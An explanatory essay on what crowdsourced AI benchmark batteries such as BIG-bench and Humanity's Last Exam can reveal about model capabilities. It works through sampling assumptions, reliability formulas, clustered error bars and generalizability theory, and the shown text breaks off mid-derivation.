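# What a crowdsourced battery of tasks can and cannot reveal about AI capabilities

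## What a crowdsourced battery is and how one is run

A crowdsourced battery is a large collection of tasks for testing AI models. Many outside contributors write the tasks, and a small group of organisers gives them to the models under common rules and reports the results together. Each task is a set of questions of one kind, such as counting objects or spotting sarcasm, and each question is called an item. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can therefore answer written questions. Researchers and policymakers treat the results as evidence of what AI can do.

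One of the best-known batteries is the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, released in 2022. Its name alludes to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. A news report from the time of release, Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench*, gives a slightly lower author count. The organisers wanted to probe existing language models and extrapolate what later ones could do.

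Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) followed in 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, so those tests gave little information about how far the models stood from human experts. *Nature* published the final account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026.

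BIG-bench has 204 tasks, whereas HLE has 2,500 individual questions, which are labeled by subject but not grouped into tasks. A BIG-bench task usually contains a hundred or more items. Researchers often use 23 of the harder tasks on their own, under the name BIG-Bench Hard, and these contain 6,511 items even after some were removed.

Newer batteries use the same method with different material. *ASI-Bench* (2026), for example, consists of 60 whole research projects from 21 contributors. HLE's name is still in use. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) compared the newest models on a test called HLE-Diamond.

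### Why organisers turn to a crowd

HLE has questions on hummingbird anatomy, Palmyrene inscriptions and higher category theory, and few AI laboratories employ people who could write all of them. BIG-bench's tasks range from linguistics and childhood development to physics, social bias and software. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that BIG-bench also includes languages other than English because anyone could submit a task.

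A crowd also brings expertise, if the organisers recruit for it. In *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety reported that questions from undergraduates tended to be too easy for the models, and it urged contributors to have at least doctoral-level training or five years in a technical job. BIG-bench's organisers complained that many earlier benchmarks took their answers from hired labellers who were neither experts nor the people who had devised the task.

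Crowdsourcing also makes a battery more independent, because a laboratory that writes its own test will tend to ask about the abilities it already has in mind. BIG-bench grew out of a 2021 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The announcement, ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, invited tasks that participants believed to be uniquely human or especially hard for models, and offered this as a way for researchers who could not afford to train a giant model to take part. The independence is only partial, since teams at Google and OpenAI ran the models, the organisers set the rules of acceptance, and the volunteers are not a cross-section of any profession.

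### From the call for tasks to a headline number

A crowdsourced battery starts with a public call for tasks. The ICLR workshop asked for tasks instead of research papers. HLE's organisers took questions until 1 November 2024 and offered prizes and co-authorship.

A BIG-bench contributor submitted a task to a shared code repository in one of two formats. The simpler format is a list of inputs, each with its target answer. The other is a short Python program that sends text to the model and processes its replies, which allows games and exchanges over several turns. An HLE contributor filled in a form with the question, the answer, a worked explanation, the subject, and a name and affiliation. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Around 14% of all the questions include an image.

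The items vary widely in difficulty. One that most children can do, from BIG-bench's object-counting task, lists nine possessions, including a plum, a flute and a violin, and the model must work out how many are fruits (six). In another BIG-bench task, the model must pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences. An ecology item in HLE, which most biologists would be unable to answer, concerns a small paired bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds, and the model must give the number of paired tendons that the bone supports.

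Submissions are then reviewed. BIG-bench's reviewers applied ten criteria. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, these included that a task make sense to humans, be unsolved by current models, and require more than "memorizing the internet". For HLE, a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. In a first round, reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these, which left 6,000 candidates. Organisers and experts chose among those in a second round. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the first release, and the organisers cut the public set to 2,500 after checking for errors and for answers that a web search would find. They also keep a private set to detect models that do suspiciously better on the public questions.

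Then the organisers run the models. For BIG-bench they used several families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody trained the models on the tasks, but each prompt held between zero and five worked examples. One task therefore yields many scores, across different models and numbers of examples. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gathered 56,143 usable records from 51 models. Human raters also did the tasks and could search the internet. HLE uses a simpler procedure, in which every model gets the same instruction to write an explanation, a final answer and a percentage for its confidence.

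BIG-bench's software scores a model by comparing its output with the target, or by computing the probability the model assigns to the target as a continuation of the input. HLE's short answers can be right in more than one form, such as a fraction or a decimal, so the organisers use a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract the final answer and judge whether it matches the reference. They instruct it not to solve the problem itself.

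Averaging reduces thousands of results to a single number. BIG-bench's tasks are scored on different scales, so Ye and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 before analysing them. On multiple-choice tasks with three worked examples, Google's BIG-G models averaged nearly 33% at a few million parameters and about 42% at over a hundred billion. HLE's main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each question counts the same, and 41% of them are in mathematics and 4% in engineering, so a ten-point gain in mathematics raises the overall score by about four points, while the same gain in engineering raises it by less than half a point.

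The *Nature* paper attaches a margin of error to each score: 2.7% ± 0.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example. The standard 95% formula for a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent items reproduces it:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.027 \times 0.973}{2500}} \approx 0.006$$

That margin accounts for chance in which items were included, treating them as if they had been drawn independently and at random, but not for the effect of using a different prompt, judge or crowd of contributors.

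The last step is to interpret the results, which both batteries' organisers did fairly carefully. The BIG-bench paper reports that average performance rose with model size but stayed well below that of humans, and that sudden improvements depended on details of how a task was specified. The HLE paper says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, which have one checkable answer, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

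### Tasks first, coverage afterwards

Professional licensing exams usually start with a specification, which lists the areas to cover and the weight of each. The examiners then commission questions to fill it. Some AI tests do the same. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe tests that choose their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that this is a mistake because AI's economic impact is very uneven. Their own GDPx covers eleven fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, with 206 tasks made by 14 specialist firms. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, took a similar approach to testing elementary skills. Their test has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four related prompts within 20 subcategories.

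A specification puts the choice of coverage in writing, where people can object to it, although the quarrel over GDP shows that this does not guarantee the right coverage. In a crowdsourced battery, the organisers describe the coverage after the tasks have arrived. HLE's organisers did intend to emphasise mathematics, because they regard it as a test of widely applicable reasoning. But the exact mix also depends on who heard about the project, who had time to write questions, and which questions survived review. The mix matters when someone wants the average to represent more than the items in it.

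### Performance and capability

A score measures performance, which is how well one model did on certain items with a certain prompt, amount of computation and scoring method. Capability is what the model could do if someone found the right way to bring it out. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if performance and capability were the same.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with three kinds of prompt. With the first, Codex had to answer directly. The second included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The third also included worked examples, but the researchers had made the reasoning invalid while leaving the final answers correct. For instance, one example simplified a logical expression on the ground that English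 does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did best with the valid examples, slightly worse with the invalid ones, and worst when it answered directly.

The model was the same throughout, so the direct-answer score understated what it could do. The higher scores are not clear evidence that Codex was following valid logic, because most of the improvement remained when the spoiled examples gave it none to follow. Some other feature of the examples must have produced much of the improvement, but it is unclear from the experiment which one.

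The amount of computation matters too. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. HLE's organisers sorted the answers of several such models by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of length up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), then fell. They conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. They may be right, but harder questions probably lead to longer answers, which alone could explain the fall.

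Scores can also make a model look more reliable than it is. On the elementary prompts of Kelly and colleagues, the top five models succeeded in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four related prompts to get credit. Whether such a model "can" do the task depends on whether "can" means that it sometimes succeeds or that it succeeds reliably.

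Success is therefore stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that answers hard items correctly has the ability to do so, unless it guessed or had already seen the answers. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt, tools or additional training that would have let it succeed. Researchers call the search for these elicitation.

### Four conclusions that go beyond the scores

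Few people care about a model's answers to questions on fruit counts or hummingbird tendons for their own sake. They want to draw further conclusions from the scores, and four are common.

1. *To other tasks.* A model does well on the battery, so it will do well on tasks that the battery leaves out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

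2. *To a ranking of models.* One model outscores another, so it is the more capable. In the same index, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone the order was reversed, 164 to 167. A battery with more programming in it could have named a different winner.

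3. *To larger future models.* Scores rise with size in a regular way, so one can extend the curve to models that do not exist yet. BIG-bench's organisers had this in mind from the start, which is why they ran the same tasks on models of so many sizes. Ye and colleagues trained a program to predict BIG-bench scores, and it accounted for more than 95% of the variance in results they had held back at random. The figure dropped to 86% when they held back whole blocks of model families and tasks. Both tests concern models that already existed, and a forecast has to go further.

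4. *To dangerous abilities.* A high score is taken as a warning that models could help someone cause mass harm, or a low one as reassurance. HLE's organisers offer their results to policymakers as a common reference point for discussing risks, among other things. Yet their call for questions ruled out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, cyberweapons and virology. Anyone who infers danger or safety from an HLE score is relying on a link between academic questions and weapons work that HLE does not measure.

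## Treating the tasks as a sample from a larger universe

Drawing conclusions about tasks outside a battery requires an assumption about how the tasks in it were chosen. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. A vocabulary test may contain forty words, but the examiner wants to know about thousands of others. Psychologists addressed this with domain sampling, which treats the test items as a sample from a much larger collection, as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of a country.

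The universe of tasks for a battery is all the tasks to which someone wants the conclusion to apply. A model's universe score is the average it would get over all of them. Nobody can observe this score because most of the tasks have never been written, so we use the average over the battery to estimate it.

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, trace one influential form of this reasoning to a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, the first on generalizability theory, which deals with the many sources of error in behavioural measurement. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, argues that most standard statistics used in testing need something like a universe of items. Without one, he thinks, testers fall into "a vicious particularism", in which adding or removing a single item changes what the test measures. BIG-Bench Hard and the full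 BIG-bench would in that case measure different things by definition, and neither could estimate anything beyond itself.

### What the argument assumes

The universe must be defined by a rule that settles whether a given task belongs to it. It also has to be large. McDonald gives the keys of Beethoven's symphonies as an example of a universe that is too small, because there are only nine symphonies and nobody can write a tenth item. Haydn's 104 symphonies may be enough to treat as unlimited, and arithmetic problems certainly are.

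The tasks also have to be a fair draw from the universe. Ideally, every task has the same chance of selection. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is often enough. It holds if, before seeing any scores, one has no reason to expect models to perform differently on the tasks in the battery than on the tasks left out.

Finally, the draws must be independent, so that drawing one task does not make a similar one more likely. A contributor who submits four versions of the same puzzle breaks this condition, even if each version is a good task.

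### How precision grows with the number of tasks

Given these assumptions, we can work out how closely a battery of $k$ tasks reflects the universe. If two such batteries, drawn separately from the universe and given to the same models, rank the models in the same way, the particular choice of tasks hardly matters.

Put the scores on each task on a scale where their variance across models is 1, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two tasks. A high $r$ means that the models which do well on one task tend to do well on another. A model's total on one battery is the sum of $k$ scores. The variance of that total has $k$ terms equal to 1, one for each task, and $k(k-1)$ terms that average $r$, one for each ordered pair of different tasks. The covariance between the two totals has $k^2$ terms that average $r$, because every task in one battery pairs with every task in the other. Dividing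 the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the batteries:

$$\frac{k^2 r}{k + k(k-1)r} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the battery's reliability. Reliability equals the squared correlation between the battery average and the universe score, so a reliability of 0.80 means a correlation of about 0.89.

| Number of tasks | Reliability if r = 0.5 | Reliability if r = 0.1 |
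|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from 24 tasks to 200 adds little reliability. More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that 200 tasks reach a reliability of 0.96 even when they correlate at only 0.1 and so have very little in common. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that if testers sample items at random and the errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, under fairly general conditions, even when the items measure many different abilities. So a reliability of 0.96 is not evidence that a battery measures one thing called intelligence or reasoning, since it may result simply from the number of tasks.

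McDonald prefers to estimate reliability another way, with a coefficient called omega. Cronbach's alpha, the most familiar coefficient, assumes that all the items reflect the common attribute equally strongly. Omega lets them differ, and it does not require the existing items to be representative of those that nobody has written. But the items must fit a model with a single common factor. Testers can check this against the data, but it is a demanding condition for a collection that ranges from childhood development to physics.

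The value of $r$ also depends on which models are tested. The models tested on BIG-bench differed enormously in size, and models that unequal will tend to keep the same order on most tasks. If $r$ is 0.5 for such a group, it drops to about 0.04 for a few leading models whose universe scores have only a fifth of the spread but whose strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks are as large as before. The reliability of 200 tasks then falls from 0.995 to 0.89, and that of 24 tasks from 0.96 to 0.49. Most leaderboard readers want to know which of two leading models is better, and a battery that separates small models from large ones almost perfectly may be a poor guide to that.

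### What more tasks cannot repair

Suppose contributors never send in tasks from half of the universe. A model averages 0.8 on the half they cover and 0.2 on the rest, so its universe score is 0.5. Every battery from these contributors will put it near 0.8, and adding more tasks will narrow the margin of error without moving the estimate toward 0.5. If the model's scores on the covered tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin is about ±0.13 with 20 tasks, ±0.04 with 200 and ±0.01 with 2,000.

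The size of the error is the missing share of the universe multiplied by the difference between the model's averages on the covered and missing parts, here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It does not depend on the number of tasks. With the same difference in averages, missing a tenth of the universe would produce an error of only 0.06. Incomplete coverage is therefore tolerable when the missing part is small or when the model does about equally well on both parts.

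Incomplete coverage can also change how models rank. A second model that scores 0.7 on the covered half and 0.5 on the missing half has a universe score of 0.6, above the first model's 0.5. But the battery will rank it second, and adding more tasks from the covered half will make people more confident in that wrong ranking.

High reliability does not rule out any of this. Two large batteries from the same contributors would agree almost perfectly, since both would miss the same half. To discover the gap, someone has to compare the battery with an independent list of what the universe should contain or try the models on tasks from elsewhere. Hong tried models on Epoch AI's own work, and the disappointing results suggest that real jobs include kinds of work that the benchmarks in the group's index barely sample or omit.

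When a battery covers every part of the universe but in the wrong proportions, poststratification can partly correct the result. Statisticians estimate the average score within each part, then weight each average by that part's share of the universe. For example, a model that gets half of HLE's mathematics questions right and a fifth of everything else would score about 32% overall, because mathematics makes up 41% of the test. For a user who cares about a universe with only 10% mathematics, the better estimate is 23%.

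Reweighting requires some tasks from each part of the larger universe. HLE has none on virology or cyberweapons, and reweighting answers about mathematics and ecology cannot produce an average for those missing fields.

### Related tasks count for less

Even where coverage is good, a battery may contain less information than its number of tasks suggests. A model's results tend to be correlated across tasks that share a contributor or a puzzle format. If the model does better than its universe score on one of these tasks, it will probably do so on the others too.

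Let $m$ be the number of tasks in each group, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, within a group, between the amounts by which a model's scores depart from its universe score. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those departures, the variance of the average over $k$ tasks is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The first factor is the variance we would get if the tasks were independent. The bracket accounts for the correlation between each task and the other $m-1$ tasks in its group. For 200 tasks in groups of 4 with a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The battery is then as precise as 200 / 1.9, or about 105, independent tasks, and the margin of error is 38% wider than it would be with 200 independent tasks.

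Adding tasks to existing groups helps little compared with adding new groups. With 50 groups and the same correlation of 0.3, a battery can never provide more information than about 167 independent tasks (50 / 0.3), however many tasks each group contains. Organisers who want to generalise should therefore prefer one task from a new contributor to a fifth variation by an existing one, provided the new contributor works on something different.

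Having fewer independent tasks barely changes the reliability coefficient. With an average correlation of 0.5 between tasks, going from 200 independent tasks to the equivalent of 105 lowers the coefficient from 0.995 to 0.991, although the error variance nearly doubles. The extra error is harmless when comparing models that vary widely in ability, but it matters when the gap between two models is about as large as the margin of error.

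Some tests include related tasks on purpose. Kelly and colleagues' elementary test, for example, groups its 544 prompts into 136 families of four, so it covers fewer skills but tests each in more depth. Because the prompts within a family are related, it would be a mistake to count all 544 as separate pieces of evidence about elementary skills in general.

### Error bars for items and for tasks

Items are grouped within tasks, just as related tasks are grouped together, but the effect of grouping can be much larger for items. BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 items across 23 tasks, or about 283 per task. Suppose a model gets 60% of the items right overall, but its success rate varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It might get 85% on one task and 35% on another.

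The usual formula, which treats all 6,511 items as independent draws, gives a margin of ±1.2 points. That is a reasonable figure for a claim about more items of the same kinds: more lists of fruit to count, more pairs of sentences with one sarcastic member. For a claim about new tasks, the sample consists of 23 draws, and the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{23}\left(0.04+\frac{0.20}{283}\right)} \approx 0.082$$

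The 0.04 is the variance between tasks, the square of 0.2. The 0.20 is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer within a task, which becomes negligible when divided by 283. The margin is therefore ±8.2 points, about seven times as wide as the one computed over items. For this purpose, the 6,511 items give about as much precision as 136 independent ones.

Writing more items for the same tasks would barely narrow the margin. With a million items in each of the 23 tasks, it would still be ±8.2 points. If the organisers instead kept the total number of items about the same but spread them over 651 tasks, with ten items each, the margin would fall to ±1.9. The standard deviation of 20 points is an illustrative assumption, but the pattern holds whenever a model's success varies much from one task to the next.

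Comparisons between two models are often more precise than these figures suggest, because both models take the same tasks and a hard task usually lowers both scores. The right way to compare them is to calculate the difference between their scores on each task and measure how much those differences vary. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin on their average over 23 tasks is ±3.3 points. A five-point lead could then be real even though the two models' separate margins overlap heavily.

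HLE has no tasks in this sense, but its questions still come in groups because contributors wrote about 2.5 each on average. Three questions from one person on Palmyrene inscriptions, for example, cover only one field. If GPT-4o's results on questions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, its published margin of ±0.6 points would grow to at least ±0.7. This modest correction doesn't account for how the score might change if different people had written the questions.

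An organiser who knows which tasks belong together can get a more realistic margin of error without a formula. They draw whole groups at random from the battery, with replacement, until they have as many groups as the battery contains, and then recompute the average. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of those averages shows how much the result depends on which groups happened to be in the battery. The groups would be tasks for BIG-Bench Hard and contributors for HLE.

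### The objection that nobody draws the tasks

All of these calculations assume that the tasks were drawn at random, and no battery has ever been built that way. A pollster can sample from a register of voters, but there is no register of possible tasks, and most possible tasks have not been thought of yet.

McDonald, who defends the idea of a universe, concedes this. He says that writing items is not like picking people at random from a population, and he conjectures that test authors usually write their best items first. Later items would then be weaker, belong less clearly to the subject, and begin to split into subtopics. If he is right, existing items are a poor guide to unwritten ones, and lengthening a test by formula is guesswork. A crowd may suffer less from this than a single author, since a battery with hundreds of contributors can collect hundreds of first ideas, but many people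 think of the same ones, which biases the battery in another way.

One reply is to give up the register and define the universe by resemblance, as all the tasks like these. The formulas then apply, at least roughly, but generalizing from the sample now depends on what "like these" means instead of on a random draw. McDonald shows that people can interpret such a phrase differently, using the example of a questionnaire about anxiety. One author extends it with items such as "I feel anxious when I am alone", and another with items about feeling anxious in a crowd. Each set of additions could look like more of the same, yet the first may partly measure how much people like company and the second how much they avoid it. Similarly, one person could extend a set of logic puzzles with harder puzzles and another with legal disputes, and both could call the result reasoning.

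The choice between two universes matters little if a long battery is a fair sample of both. If the battery's reliability is $R$ for each universe, the two sets of universe scores must correlate at $2R-1$ or more. With a reliability of 0.80, they could correlate as weakly as 0.6. With 0.995, the minimum is 0.99, and the two universes would rank models almost identically. But the reliability figure describes a universe only if the battery is a fair sample of it. A set of puzzles may be a fair sample of further puzzles and a very poor sample of legal disputes, but its reliability is computed from the puzzles alone, so it would be 0.995 either way.

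A second reply divides the inference into two steps. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, derived formulas for analyzing experiments. The formulas rest on assumptions only about how the experimenter selects the conditions, not about how the things under study behave. Cornfield and Tukey also discuss the limits of such formulas, in a passage that Jessica (2024) quotes at length in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*. If a geneticist experiments on fruit flies of one race, the statistics support conclusions about that race only. The geneticist will usually extend those conclusions to the species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects, often wisely. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to crossing a river by way of an island. Statistics provides the bridge from the near bank to the island, and knowledge of the subject provides the bridge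 from the island to the far bank.

Generalizing from a battery's scores takes two steps. The first is from the scores to the universe of tasks that the same collection process could have produced. The second is from that universe to whatever the user cares about, such as office work or scientific research. Error bars and reliability coefficients apply only to the first step. To justify the second, someone has to argue that the skills involved are the same, or show that earlier scores predicted success in the real work.

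Cornfield and Tukey add that an experimenter can move the island, and may do well to bring it closer to the far bank even if this weakens the statistical bridge, particularly when knowledge of the subject is poor. Replacing some of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with very different ones, such as drafting a contract or planning a delivery route, would probably make a model's scores more uneven. If the standard deviation between tasks rose from 20 points to 30, the margin of error would grow from ±8.2 points to ±12.3. The result would be less precise but closer to what an employer wants to know. Organisers who care only about narrow error bars have a reason to collect similar tasks instead.

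The division is not entirely clean. One reader commenting on Jessica's post doubts that the first bridge is ever purely statistical, and task batteries support that doubt. For instance, the margin of error depends on whether two tasks belong to the same group, and deciding that takes some knowledge of language or mathematics. The distinction is still useful, because without it a small margin of error on the first bridge could be mistaken for confidence in the whole inference.

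Cornfield and Tukey answer the objection only in part, because they do not show that anyone can sample the universe of all useful tasks. They show that one can do without such a sample if one argues separately for extending the conclusions to that universe. Another comment on the same post describes psychology researchers who did not make that separate argument. They drew broad conclusions from small experiments and, when the experiments failed to replicate, emphasised how narrow the original conditions had been.

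### The universe that a call for volunteers defines

McDonald tests whether a universe exists by asking whether one can see, from the items so far, how to write another of the same kind. BIG-bench's object-counting task plainly passes this test, and a short program could produce new lists indefinitely. The battery as a whole does not pass, because someone who had read all 204 tasks could not tell from their content whether a proposed 205th belonged. It could be about almost anything. Tasks belonged to BIG-bench because volunteers submitted them and the reviewers accepted them.

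The universe that best fits a crowdsourced battery is therefore defined by the procedure used to collect it. It contains the tasks that similar volunteers would have submitted if the same call had reached them, and that the same reviewers would have accepted. Exchangeability is a fair approximation within that universe because, among similar researchers, chance played a large part in who heard about the project or had time to contribute. The collected tasks should therefore resemble the ones that other researchers would have submitted.

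Organisers can check part of this by dividing the contributors at random into two halves and seeing whether both halves' tasks rank the models the same way. A stricter check would be to repeat the call for tasks through other channels, such as professional associations instead of machine-learning conferences. If the rankings still agreed, the peculiarities of the first group of contributors would be less of a concern.

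Most users have a different universe of tasks in mind. An employer thinks of the tasks in a certain job, and a government thinks of tasks that would help someone build a weapon. A call for volunteers doesn't sample from either universe. It resembles a phone-in poll, where only people who heard the question and cared enough to answer respond. Such a poll can still be informative if the callers' views are close to everyone else's, but a large number of calls is not evidence that they are.

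A universe of tasks defined by the procedure for collecting them also changes as models improve. BIG-bench and HLE both favoured material that the models of the time failed, so the same call for submissions today would exclude many of the tasks originally accepted.

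## Splitting score differences into their sources with generalizability theory

A model's score depends partly on which tasks the battery contains. A different prompt, answer format or judge might also have changed the score, and might have helped some models more than others. Generalizability theory estimates how much each of these sources contributes to the differences between scores, then predicts how well another test design would work. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the full theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Recent studies that apply it to AI mostly follow Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

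### Finding the sources of variance

The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, the thing the scores are meant to distinguish. In an exam this is usually the student, and in a battery it is usually the model, but it could also be a training method. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. That spread is error for someone comparing training methods, but not for someone choosing among the ten finished models.

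The researcher then lists the facets (the conditions of measurement that could have been different) and decides which alternatives would have been equally acceptable, a decision that statistics cannot settle. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) points out that rewording an instruction just gives another prompt for the same test, but adding a grading criterion to it makes a different test.

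In the simplest design, every model takes every task. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on object counting and 0.5 on sarcasm, and model B scores 0.6 on both. The overall average is 0.65. Model A's average is 0.05 above that, and the average on counting is 0.10 above it, so one would expect A to score 0.80 on counting. It actually scores 0.90. The extra 0.10 is an interaction: A does better on counting than its general level and the easiness of the task would predict. In symbols, the score of model $m$ on task $t$ is

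$$X_{mt} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_t + \nu_{mt,e}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_m$ and $\nu_t$ are the effects of the model and the task, and $\nu_{mt,e}$ is the interaction plus random error. Each effect has a variance, called a variance component.

One score per model on each task isn't enough to separate the interaction from the error, because A's extra 0.10 might be a real strength or a lucky run. Repeated runs can separate them if each run generates a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models judge each answer three times and found that the service relaying the requests had returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

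A G study (short for generalizability study) estimates the variance components. One common way is to compute mean squares, as in analysis of variance. For $n_m$ models and $n_t$ tasks,

$$\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mt}}{n_t}, \qquad \sigma^2_t = \frac{MS_t - MS_{mt}}{n_m}, \qquad \sigma^2_{mt,e} = MS_{mt}$$

The subtraction is needed because model averages would differ somewhat by chance even if all models were equally good. With 20 models and 24 tasks, mean squares of 0.27 for models, 0.83 for tasks and 0.030 for the remainder give variance components of 0.010, 0.040 and 0.030, respectively.

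Sometimes the subtraction produces a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. Researchers usually replace the estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. A reported zero may therefore mean only that the variance was too small for the study to detect.

### Ranking models and measuring their level

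On a scale from 0 to 1, the three components have standard deviations of 0.10 for models' universe scores, 0.20 for task difficulty, and about 0.17 for the interaction and error combined. The last is large compared with the differences between models.

A D study, or decision study, uses the components to predict how other designs would perform. The answer depends on what the scores are for. When all models take the same tasks, a hard task lowers everyone's score and leaves the ranking alone, so only the interaction and error matter. When someone wants to know a model's level, the difficulty of the tasks matters as well, because a harder set would have produced a lower score. Averaging over $n_t$ tasks divides both kinds of error by $n_t$. The generalizability coefficient, for ranking, and the dependability coefficient, for level, are

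$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt,e}}{n_t}}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{mt,e}}{n_t}}$$

With 8 tasks, the error for ranking is 0.030 / 8 = 0.00375, and the coefficient is 0.010 / 0.01375, or 0.73. The error for level is 0.070 / 8 = 0.00875, which gives a coefficient of 0.53. With 24 tasks, the coefficients rise to 0.89 for ranking and 0.77 for level. In this simple design, the ranking coefficient equals the Spearman–Brown reliability for a correlation of 0.25 between tasks.

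Leaderboard readers need the ranking coefficient. The dependability coefficient matters when a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, or when someone compares results from two batteries with different tasks. With 24 tasks, the 95% margin is about ±10.6 points, so a model whose universe score is exactly 70% could average 60% or 80%.

### How the choice of models changes the result

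As with the Spearman–Brown formula, reliability drops when the models have similar universe scores. If the variance between models were 0.001 instead of 0.010 (a standard deviation of about 3 points) and the other components stayed the same, the ranking coefficient with 24 tasks would fall from 0.89 to 0.44.

| Number of tasks | Ranking, varied models | Level, varied models | Ranking, close rivals | Level, close rivals |
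|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, 24 tasks correctly order a random pair of models from the varied group about 89% of the time, and a random pair of close rivals about 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ranking the close rivals as reliably as 24 tasks rank the varied group would take 240 tasks.

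Anand observed this drop in real data from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). On a set of questions chosen because systems' scores on them differed widely, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance. Among ten leading models, they accounted for only 1.9%. On Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult user requests, the share fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.7%, although Anand had only 17 of its questions. Removing weaker models from a comparison can therefore take away most of a test's power to separate the rest, but it doesn't always do so.

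For this reason, a coefficient published without a list of the models is hard to interpret. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, recommend estimating it again whenever the set of competitors changes. Anand prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that the test can detect:

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

Here $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the error variance for ranking. In the example above, with 24 tasks, this is 9.8 points for both groups of models. It is also easier to estimate, because it does not involve the variance between systems. In Anand's data its uncertainty was about 7%, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems.

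### Adding contributors, items and prompts

In a crowdsourced battery, items belong to tasks and tasks belong to contributors. If each of $n_c$ contributors supplies $n_t$ tasks with $n_i$ items each, the error variance for ranking becomes

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_c n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi,e}}{n_c n_t n_i}$$

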